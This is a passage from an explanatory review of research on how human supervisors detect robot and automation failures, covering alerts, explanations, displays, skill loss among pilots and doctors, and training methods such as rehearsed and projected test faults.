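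This selection also makes distraction look more common than it is. For example, if operators looked at their phones 20% of the time, and missed 90% of faults while doing so but only 10% otherwise, phones would feature in 69% of the missed faults (0.18 out of 0.26). An employer who read only accident reports would overestimate how often staff are distracted, but would be right to regard distraction as dangerous.

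Hindsight is harder to correct for, because everyone who reads an accident report already knows which signs mattered. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the car towards a colleague standing with a bicycle and could see her from 637 feet away. But he was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. The NTSB partly allowed for hindsight by accepting that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the pedestrian until the car left the curve.

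Some of the signs that the Royal Majesty's officers missed were also clearer than others at the time. The first "buoy" appeared on the radar when and where the chief officer expected it, and buoys in the shipping lane carry yellow lights like the one the lookout reported. The red lights were stronger evidence that the ship was off course, since they probably came from radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the lane cannot normally see. Fishermen also radioed a cruise ship, giving a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The NTSB judged it reasonable that he did not respond, because the call sounded routine and gave him no reason to think the ship was his.

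## Trials of alerts, displays and explanations

The Royal Majesty's officers might have noticed their GPS failure within minutes if the receiver had sounded a proper alarm. Researchers have tested several ways for robots to inform their operators better, such as asking for help, explaining a failure or showing the information the software is acting on. Many of these trials begin only after the robot has stopped, so they provide more evidence about how people diagnose a fault and choose a remedy than about how they notice the fault.

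### Robots that ask for help

Most participants in the tunnel study wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it, and the same research group has since built a robot that does. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of alert. One followed a fixed rule and went off when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or the area it had explored had not grown for ten seconds. The second condition would probably have flagged the wasteful route that nearly everybody missed in the tunnels, because the robot was driving through ground it had already mapped. But a fixed rule does not account for whether the robot is about to free itself or whether the operator can help.

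For the other kind of alert, the researchers trained a neural network on 134 simulated missions based on data from the tunnel study. It works in three steps:

1. The software keeps a short record of the robot's movements, the ground it has newly explored and the obstacles around it.
2. From this record, it predicts how well the robot would get on alone and how much progress would follow if a person helped.
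3. It estimates the long-term value of carrying on and of asking for help, and chooses whichever is higher.

The predictions in the second step are extra training exercises that teach the network to pick out what matters for the third step. They don't trigger alerts directly. The researchers later found that most alerts came when the software predicted little progress without help. At those moments, alerts were more frequent if it also predicted that help would work.

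The values in the third step come from a points system. The network gains a point whenever the robot covers new ground and loses one when it doesn't. An alert followed by help and progress earns the network between six and 11 points. If nobody responds to an alert, the network loses a point if the robot recovers anyway and gains one if it stays stuck. Because this system credits the operator even when the robot would have recovered alone, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

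Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor site. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order. They also had to check the labels the robot gave to objects it had photographed, so their attention was divided, much like the care worker's.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
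| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 19% more ground with learned alerts than with none, and the statistical evidence for this is strong. The evidence for fewer alerts and a higher success rate is weaker, with p-values just under 0.05. Trust did not change significantly. It was slightly higher with the fixed rule, perhaps because people could see why a stopped robot was asking for help.

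Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session under the fixed rule and nearly seven under the learned policy, while unsuccessful ones fell from about nine to four. The main gain was therefore fewer useless interruptions. Successful alerts may have fallen slightly because the robot needed help less often, or because it stayed silent when it needed help. Jiang and colleagues did not measure missed faults, and an unsuccessful alert could mean that the operator ignored it, that the help was poor or that the robot hadn't needed any.

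Participants said that alerts were most useful while they were busy with the labels, which fits the attentional account of complacency. But an alert based on progress would not catch the patrol robot's slipped position, because the robot still covers the corridor at its usual speed.

Well-timed alerts may partly make up for an operator's lack of expertise. Simulated novices who received alerts with learned timing helped the robot explore 217 square metres, compared with 199 for simulated experts whose alerts followed a fixed rule. However, the simulated operators always responded immediately, which real operators with other work to do cannot.

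### Why people stop answering alerts

At the fixed rule's rate, an operator would get 816 alerts in an eight-hour shift. People who get too many alerts may start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. This could plausibly happen with Spot, but a ten-minute session is too short to show whether it would.

Answering an alert takes time, which the operator wastes if the alert is false. If one alert in 16 is real, as in the earlier benchmark example, the chance that the first 20 are all false is (15/16)^20, or about 27.5%. A care worker who has walked down the corridor 20 times for nothing has good reason to expect another wasted walk. All the alerts look the same on the tablet, so the worker can't ignore only the false ones. Once they stop going, they also stop finding out which alerts were real.

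A detector that catches more failures can therefore leave more of them unresolved. In a hypothetical example, one detector catches 90% of failures but raises so many alerts that staff answer only half of them, real or false, so they deal with 45% of failures. If a more selective detector catches 70% and staff answer nine alerts in ten, they deal with 63%. A company that tested the detectors without staff would choose the first, although the second leads to more failures being dealt with.

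### Advice that is sometimes wrong

*A Tale of Two Suggestions* (2020), an experiment on faulty advice by Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, comes closest to testing this with a robot. They recruited 200 people online, most of whom encountered a robot no more than three times a year. Each had to help a robot fetch a cup in a mock apartment after something had gone wrong, such as the cup being in another room or hidden behind a jug. Participants chose from 17 actions, watched a video of the result and had up to 20 attempts.

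Each participant saw suggested diagnoses, recommended actions, both or neither. The advice was always right for some groups. For others it was wrong on the second and twelfth attempts (which the researchers call 90% accuracy) or on the second, fifth, twelfth and fifteenth (80%).

People followed the suggested diagnoses less often when they were less accurate. Among those who saw only diagnoses, the median rate fell from 88% with perfect advice to 66% at the lowest accuracy. Alert fatigue could explain this fall, or people may have recognised bad advice and rejected it. Accuracy had no clear effect on how often people followed recommended actions.

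Diagnoses helped people name the problem, but recommended actions did more to help them solve it. Everyone who received perfect action recommendations got the robot to the couch with the cup. Banerjee and colleagues recommend showing both, partly because a diagnosis seemed to protect people from the effects of a wrong recommendation. The evidence for this is tentative. When the advice was wrong, the diagnosis and the recommendation were both wrong, so the experiment could not test whether a correct diagnosis would help people notice a bad recommendation.

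Participants did worst at 90% accuracy, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overtrust. The timing of the bad advice makes this doubtful. Both groups with faulty advice got their first bad suggestion on the second attempt. After that, the 90% group got only correct advice until the twelfth attempt, so trusting it should have helped them. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because each group had only 20 people. In the worst-performing group, 60% solved the problem, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

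### What an explanation needs to contain

Telling an onlooker that a robot has failed to pick something up adds little to what they can see. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what else a novice needs to know. They showed 70 people online a simulated robot that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter but stopped for one of six reasons. They had already excluded ten others who identified every cause without help, assuming they weren't novices.

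Each participant first diagnosed six failures with no explanation and then 12 more under one of five conditions:

- no explanation
- the action that failed ("could not find the object")
- the failed action and the reason, for example that the object was hidden from view
- the failed action and the last step the robot had completed
- all three pieces of information

People identified failures better when the explanation gave the reason for the failure than when it named only actions or when there was no explanation. Mentioning the last completed step also helped, compared with no explanation. The full explanation was especially valuable for internal faults, which leave no visible sign in the scene. Novices miss these faults because the robot doesn't show them, not because they watch carelessly, so a sentence from the robot can help.

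The benefit for choosing a remedy was less consistent. The differences between explanations were not statistically significant overall, although people who were told the reason improved more than those who were told nothing.

Das and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand. Nobody could do that for every failure in every home, so they trained a neural network to write explanations from the robot's internal data and tested it with 41 more people in a simulated office. Participants identified failures better with the generated explanations than with none, and about as well as with handwritten ones. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained ten versions of the network and chose the one that did best on the same office scenes that participants later saw. With no more than 15 people per group, the study could also have missed a real difference between generated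 and handwritten explanations.

In both experiments, the robot had visibly stopped and participants knew something was wrong. The explanations helped them recognise the cause and find a remedy, but the experiments could not show whether anyone would have noticed a fault if the robot had kept going.

#### Before or after the failure

An explanation can also come before the robot fails. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues filmed a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. A researcher interfered by emptying the screw bin, moving it or putting the tray out of reach. The 186 online participants each watched three videos and chose the cause of each failure from a list.

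In the first version, the robot only announced that it could not complete its task. In the second, it reported after the failure which step had gone wrong, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. In the third, the software kept checking the assumptions behind each step, such as whether the tray was within reach. When an assumption no longer held, the robot explained why it would be unable to continue.

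| What had gone wrong | No explanation | Explained after | Explained before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% correct | 38% | 63% |
| Somebody had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was too far away | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early explanations were clearly the best, and 127 participants preferred them. But they also gave the underlying reason for the failure, while the late explanations named only the step that had failed. Das's results suggest that the reason alone could account for much of the gain. To separate the effects of timing and content, LeMasurier and colleagues would have needed a robot that gave the same full reason after failing. An early warning also lets someone refill a bin before the robot reaches into it, an advantage that their multiple-choice question could not measure.

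### Trust without understanding

The late explanations improved people's opinion of the robot more than their understanding of it. On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 3.66 with no explanation to 4.08, and participants' confidence in the cause they chose rose from 5.21 to 5.72. They also rated the late explanations twice as high for helping them understand the failure. But the average share of correct answers across the three failures rose only from 39% to 45%, and there was no rise for the failure in which somebody had moved the bin.

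When the bin was empty, about 52% of people who heard the late explanation wrongly concluded that the robot could not detect the screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard no explanation. The robot's statement was true, because it had not detected a screw, but there were no screws to detect. A worker who drew the same conclusion might clean the camera instead of refilling the bin.

The trust scores are averages over all three failures, so they cannot show that the people who trusted the robot more were the ones who misunderstood it. They do show that a designer should not rely on ratings to decide whether an explanation works. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024) compared head and arm movements, projected images and speech as ways for a robot to explain its failures. Participants found speech the most humanlike, which is useful for designing a likeable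 robot, but a supervisor also has to find the fault.

A fluent explanation can raise trust by suggesting that the software has already identified the problem, so the listener has less reason to check. It is good evidence about a fault only if the robot would have given a different explanation had the facts been different. The patrol robot does not meet this condition. If its tablet showed "I visited all 12 rooms and found nobody on the floor" instead of "patrol complete", the care worker would have a fuller and more reassuring message based on the same wrong estimate of its position.

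### Showing what the robot believes

A person who knows the facts can catch a robot's error about its surroundings if the display shows the robot's version of the scene in enough detail to compare with the real one. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (Frijns and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 31 visitors to a technology museum in Vienna. The visitors put six objects, such as a tape measure and a bottle of wood glue, on a set of shelves. A humanoid robot called Pepper scanned the shelves and reported a location for each object by speech, on its tablet, or both. The visitors had to confirm or reject the report.

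The errors were real mistakes by the object-detection software, and Pepper did not detect them, so the visitors' task was closer to catching a silent failure than most tasks in this field. Visitors judged correctly whether there was an object error in about 90% of 93 interactions, many of which contained no such error. In the 39 interactions that did, visitors fully identified the errors in 31 (79%).

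Visitors who identified an error did not always correct the robot. In seven of those 31 cases, the visitor told Pepper that its report was right and mentioned the error only on a questionnaire afterwards. Visitors therefore accurately identified an error and objected to Pepper's report for at most 24 of the 39 faulty reports (62%). In three cases, visitors noticed one error but missed or did not report another, so finding one fault may lead people to stop looking for others.

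Most visitors (23) preferred speech and the tablet together. Five of the nine misjudgements came with speech alone. That is too few to prove that speech is worse, but it plausibly is, because users have to remember a spoken list, whereas a picture stays on the screen while they check each object. One visitor accepted a spoken report that left out three of the six objects, apparently because the robot was correct about the ones it did mention.

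Many visitors also tested the robot by hiding objects or turning them round, and they did so more often as the sessions went on. Frijns and colleagues call the resulting errors productive failures because they help people learn the robot's limits. People could test a new robot at home in much the same way, by hiding a mug and asking for it, as long as nothing dangerous depends on the answer. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from an error. One visitor left a roll of solder beside the shelves, and Pepper reported that it was on a shelf. The visitor concluded that the robot looked for a fixed list of objects, but the error occurred because the researchers had defined the shelf area slightly too wide.

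The visitors had only six objects to check, and the robot asked them to do it. A care worker could check a similar display of 12 rooms, perhaps with a photograph of each door, and might notice that the entry for room 9 showed room 8. But after months without a fault, and with other work to do, the same person might stop looking at the photographs.

#### Correcting a mistaken robot

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that lets its user ask about its beliefs and correct them. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. Under shared control, the user guides the arm with a joystick and the software helps complete the movement.

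Suppose the arm won't pick up a green mug, and the user asks why. A language model searches the robot's stored knowledge in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot know what a mug is?
2. Is picking up the mug already possible, so that the user is mistaken about the problem?
3. Has the robot located this particular mug?
4. Is something blocking the action, such as an object already in the gripper?

If the robot hasn't located the mug, it tells the user, who can reply that there is one on the counter. The software then looks for the mug in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the software adds the mug to the robot's model of the room anyway.

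The researchers tested the software on 40 recorded situations, each run three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object. Its explanations of blocked actions were right 79% of the time, and its suggestions for recovery 78%. Some errors occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the score for blocked actions to 92%.

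No users took part in this evaluation, so it can't show whether people would understand the explanations or recognise the wrong ones. Letting the user overrule the robot is also risky. If the user insists that a microwave is open, the software records it as open, which corrects the robot's model if the user is right but adds a fault if the user is wrong. The user also has to notice a problem before asking about it, and the system responds mainly to questions about why an action isn't possible.

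### Reading the operator's reactions

People who see a robot make a mistake may frown, laugh or mutter before they report it. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that uses such reactions as a warning. Two cameras record the user's face, and software looks for small muscle movements that people tend to make when a robot errs. The arm pauses if more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction to an error and the arm was moving or had moved in the previous three seconds. Speech that suggests surprise can also trigger a pause. The robot then asks a neutral question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"

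The question helps prevent false alarms because, if the user answers that all is well, the software temporarily requires stronger evidence before it pauses again. Participants didn't seem to mind the needless questions, though they might over a full shift. Some took the questions as a sign that the robot was paying attention.

In one trial, 28 people built a small bench with a robot and then directed it to pack boxes. For half of them, the robot used a system that read their faces and speech for reactions to errors. For the others, it responded only when they reported an error. In the bench task, errors were registered after an average of 9.0 seconds with face and speech reading and 11.2 seconds without it. In the packing task, the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds. Reactions triggered 38.5% of the system's detections in the bench task and 53.8% in the packing task, and users reported the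 rest aloud.

The face-reading software also worked for packing, which is encouraging because the researchers had trained it on data from an assembly task. But in the packing task, detecting errors from reactions was not significantly faster than detecting them from spoken reports. Users of the new system also reported errors sooner than users of the other robot, perhaps because a robot that asks questions encourages people to speak up. The question may be as useful as the face reading for people who are reluctant to report errors. One participant doubted that the robot could fix a mistake and hadn't planned to report it until the robot asked how things were going. Another felt uncomfortable criticising the robot.

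Stiber and colleagues report that the new system detected all the errors, but they counted only errors that participants said they had noticed, and people can't react to errors they haven't noticed.

Even people who notice a mistake may not show it. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) used videos of 40 people who each had six conversations about recipes with a talking robot head. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The researchers could compare participants' faces with the participants' own judgements, which earlier studies had not done.

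The best of several face-reading models scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same approach could recognise obvious confusion, scoring 0.78 on short clips of people who looked clearly confused. The researchers then asked 17 people to judge 20 of the conversation clips without sound. Their judgements were right 56% of the time on average, although answering "no mistake" for every clip would have scored 70%. They also agreed with one another no more than chance.

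These results are compatible with Stiber's. A robot arm that drops a pipe or puts nuts in the office box may provoke a stronger reaction than a robot that makes an odd remark about a recipe, and Stiber's system also used speech and asked before it acted. The button may also have made facial feedback unnecessary. Janssens and colleagues suggest that robots should invite feedback where they need it. Their participants used the button to mark 27% of exchanges as mistakes, and an onlooker could not have reliably identified most of these from the participants' faces.

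## Studies of skill loss and training

Operators may lack a skill because they stopped practising it when a machine took over the work, as Bainbridge argued of experts, or because they never learned it. A single test can't distinguish these causes. Suppose two warehouse supervisors each notice half of the boxes that a robot puts on the wrong shelf. One stocked shelves by hand for ten years and used to notice nine in ten, while the other started after the robots arrived. They need different training, because the newcomer has to learn what a misplaced box looks like and the experienced supervisor only needs practice. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them before and after the machine takes over, or compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

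### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, pilots learned to fly on instruments and then did not fly for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 Boeing 747 pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

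The 16 pilots' hand-flying held up well in a simulator. During the arrival and approach, neither switching off automation nor a lack of recent practice significantly affected their errors. Yet only two pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, switched off. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one hand-flying condition and two of 32 in the other.

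The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but the pilots had stopped keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

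Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
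| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many struggled to respond. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Novices in the tunnel study, who had no expertise to lose, also noticed trouble quickly but responded poorly.

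The study is only indirect evidence of skill loss, because nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation. Casner and colleagues inferred the loss from the pilots' accounts of their early training. All 16 recalled considerable training in radio navigation, but three did not recall considerable training in handling puzzling instrument readings and may never have been good at it. The copilot worked for the researchers and had orders not to point out problems, so a real crew would probably have done better.

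Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation is doing instead of thinking about something else. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might also make more errors during the test without having lost any skill.

Other studies found more damage to hand-flying skills. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots with very different levels of practice and training, and found that these differences significantly affected how they flew a manual approach. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. These findings are compatible with Casner's, because Casner and colleagues counted a speed deviation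 as an error only above ten knots and an altitude deviation only above 300 feet. A pilot could therefore become noticeably less precise without making an error that counted.

For most robot supervisors, thinking skills matter more than manual skills. A care worker needs little dexterity to stop a patrol robot, but must know which room it should visit next. Remote operators who steer a humanoid's arms need both kinds of skill.

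### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During colonoscopies, doctors search video for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 doctors at four Polish centres worked without this software, before and after the centres introduced it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

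The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of the 648 patients they examined with the AI off (22.4%) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could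 lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which could significantly affect how many adenomas they found. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained.

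The results with the AI on give another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant. In an analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, so the rate with AI should have gone up if the Polish patients and working conditions had stayed the same. A heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas could explain why the rates fell both with and without AI. Loss of skill could also explain it, if doctors overlooked more of the growths that the software missed, so these figures don't identify the cause.

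*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in doctors' unaided performance over three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed improved in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. This study was observational too, and a general improvement over those years could have hidden a small loss of skill.

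Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. A doctor might search each frame less closely but expose more of the bowel wall. This shift becomes dangerous when the tool is missing or wrong and nobody has kept up the old skill. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials. A trial comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't during the same months would answer most of the objections.

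### Little direct evidence from robot operators

Evidence of skill loss among robot operators is limited. Most of the experiments with robots lasted less than a day, and the five-week hospital study tested what staff knew about the robot, not how well they could do its job themselves. A care home could fill part of this gap by testing how well staff do a round without a robot, both before a patrol robot arrives and six months later, and comparing their results with those of staff at a home that has no robot.

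The pilots and doctors had skills from decades of experience that they could lose, so their results may carry over to care workers, who know their residents and what a proper round involves. The results are less relevant to householders with a new humanoid, who know how to load a dishwasher and will probably not forget, but have never learned how a robot mistakes one object for another. Somebody has to teach them this, because refresher sessions can't restore knowledge they never had.

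### Practice, warnings and first-hand failures

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey doubt that simple practice or instructions are enough to prevent complacency and bias. They also report that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second supervisor might not solve the problem either.

More time with a machine may even make matters worse. In a flight simulation, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice and either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. According to the abstract, high, constant reliability increased complacency. The abstract mentions no benefit from the extra half hour, though training length may still have made a difference. An hour with dependable automation may mostly teach people that it is dependable, and so lead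 them to stop checking it.

Training can show people the automation failing. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. The aid failed for some participants during training. The researchers measured complacency directly by recording how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

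Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more. Insufficient checking was still a problem, and people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked little. The evidence is good that experiencing failures makes people check advice more, but much weaker that it reduces the errors that result from not checking. With about 12 people in each group, even a fall from four people misled to one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

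This result is consistent with the review's claim about simple practice. People learn little about a reliable aid's failures from ordinary practice, but a failure in training changes how often they expect the aid to fail. An operator who underestimates how often a robot fails will check it too rarely, as the earlier model of how often to look implies.

By the same logic, novices who see many failures in an hour of training may conclude that the robot fails constantly and take time from their residents to watch it. The extra checking could also fade after months in which the robot works properly, and an experiment that ends soon after the training can't show how long it lasts.

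### Teaching people how the robot works

Extra checking helps only if people recognise what they see. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues tested whether a little technical knowledge would help 122 lay users explain a robot's errors. The robot learned the names of objects, but it could identify an object only by a black-and-white marker attached to it. It also understood only exact phrases and needed each step in a fixed order.

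Some participants first watched an instruction video about the robot's hardware and software. Its wording avoided comparisons with people, for example by stating that a microphone "is used to process speech input" rather than that the robot can "hear". Others saw a live display of what the robot was detecting, what speech it had recognised and which step it was on. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

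Everyone then watched three interactions that went wrong. In one, a person turned the marker away from the camera. In another, the person said "It is a cup" when the robot could only process "This is a cup". In the last, the person named the object before showing it.

People who had both the video and the display gave significantly more correct explanations than people who had only one or neither. Alone, neither the video (p = 0.22) nor the display (p = 0.75) made a significant difference across the three errors combined. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that people with only the video couldn't see what was happening inside the robot, while people with only the display didn't know how to read it. They also think the display alone made people worse at explaining two of the errors, but those differences were not significant.

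Participants explained the hidden marker far more often than the other two errors, probably because scanning a marker resembles scanning a barcode. The video alone did seem to help with this error (p = 0.016). People who liked technology did no better than the rest, which is encouraging for employers who want to train ordinary staff.

However, the robot announced each time that something had gone wrong, and the person made the mistakes. The experiment therefore tested whether people could diagnose a failure, not whether they would notice a silent one. None of the test videos showed an error-free interaction, so the experiment also can't show whether the training would cause false alarms.

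Choosing what to teach is difficult, and experts may be poor judges of it. For *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 60 specialists, asking them to explain a robot's learning algorithm to lay users. The team received nine usable explanations, nearly all of which relied on concepts that lay users did not understand. It therefore proposes finding out what users already believe, comparing this with the concepts that experts consider important, then teaching what is missing and correcting what is wrong.

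A trainer could begin by asking care workers how they think the patrol robot determines which room it is in. Someone who believes it reads the door numbers needs to learn that it estimates its position and can be off by one door. The trainer should also test the staff afterwards, because the hospital tutorial made people more confident even about features it had not covered.

### Returning control at intervals

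Temporarily giving a task back to the operator can improve monitoring as well as preserve skill. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, automation monitored the gauges in the flight task. All groups caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Two of the groups then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more of the automation's failures after it came back on.

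In one of these groups, only people who had been monitoring poorly got the task back. An employer could therefore limit the extra work to those who need it, if someone measures how well each person monitors. But the experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show how often a supervisor would need a turn at manual control during months of work.

The value of manual practice depends on what the person does during it. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think that following the flight director's commands by hand probably doesn't keep instrument scanning sharp, because the machine still determines what the pilot does. Steering a patrol robot along a route set by its software would have the same weakness. A care worker who walks the round and decides which room to check next practises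 the decision-making that supervision depends on.

How much is lost by working without the machine depends on how much better the machine is. If a manual round takes 20 minutes and the robot does eight rounds a night, walking every fourth one takes 40 minutes a night, though some of that time is useful because the residents get a visit. In colonoscopy, the loss falls on patients. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the trials that Zhou cites, switching it off for 100 of every 1,000 patients would leave about eight more people with an undetected adenoma.

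Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods without AI, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. They did not test the idea. The Polish study gives it little support, because its doctors still worked without AI in 47% of colonoscopies after the software arrived. If they lost skill, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it, and if they didn't, the study gives no reason to schedule more. Practising in simulation would at least avoid giving real patients a less thorough examination.

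### Rehearsing failures

Airline pilots already rehearse faults during regular training, but this doesn't guarantee that they can handle new ones. Seven of the pilots in Casner's study said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better with any of the three faults than the other nine. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may have pilots rehearse only a few familiar failures, which teaches them those cases but not how to approach an unfamiliar one.

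A care home that rehearsed only a robot stuck at a door would have the same problem. Its staff would learn to free the robot, but not to question a patrol that ran smoothly and ended one room early. Varied rehearsals should help more, although this has not yet been shown for robot supervisors. Rehearsals should also include harmless oddities, such as a robot that pauses and then frees itself. The tunnel study's novices intervened too early partly because they did not know when to wait, and training only on real faults would encourage that mistake.

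Rehearsals take staff away from their regular work, and somebody has to keep writing new scenarios. Computer-based practice would cost less than practice with a real robot. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based practice can maintain cognitive flying skills, and following a robot's position on a map is a similar kind of task. But practice on a computer can't teach someone to notice the sound of a worn wheel.

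### Test faults in normal work

Airport security staff get much of their practice at finding weapons during ordinary shifts. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to respond as if the weapon were real. A message then reveals that it was a test. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners regular feedback and gives their employer an estimate of how often they miss weapons.

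One argument for training supervisors with frequent faults is that people miss rare targets more often in laboratory experiments. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mostly made people less willing to report a target. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay more willing to report targets when they became rare again.

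Test faults would therefore probably increase both hits and false alarms. The care worker in the earlier signal detection example had become reluctant to intervene. If test faults restored the worker's original criterion, the worker would catch two or three more of the ten real faults but make 40 more needless stops. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a missed fault means a resident lies on the floor all night, but not if it means towels arrive late.

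Test faults also let managers measure a hit rate, which ordinary records can't provide. A few tests give only a rough figure. If staff catch 12 of 20 test faults, the hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. A manager should not use a result like that to rank individual care workers.

A weekly five-minute test takes up only a little over four hours a year. The main risk is that staff will start to assume any strange behaviour is another test. The system should therefore reveal a test only after the person has responded, and a test must never delay help. For example, a patrol robot could show a photograph of the wrong door on the tablet while its software still sends an alert if it detects a fall.

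The test faults must also resemble real ones. If they are all easy to see, staff will score well but still miss subtle failures. But a test fault has to leave some sign that a careful person could find. If the tablet and the corridor both look normal, a miss is evidence of a poor display rather than a poor supervisor.
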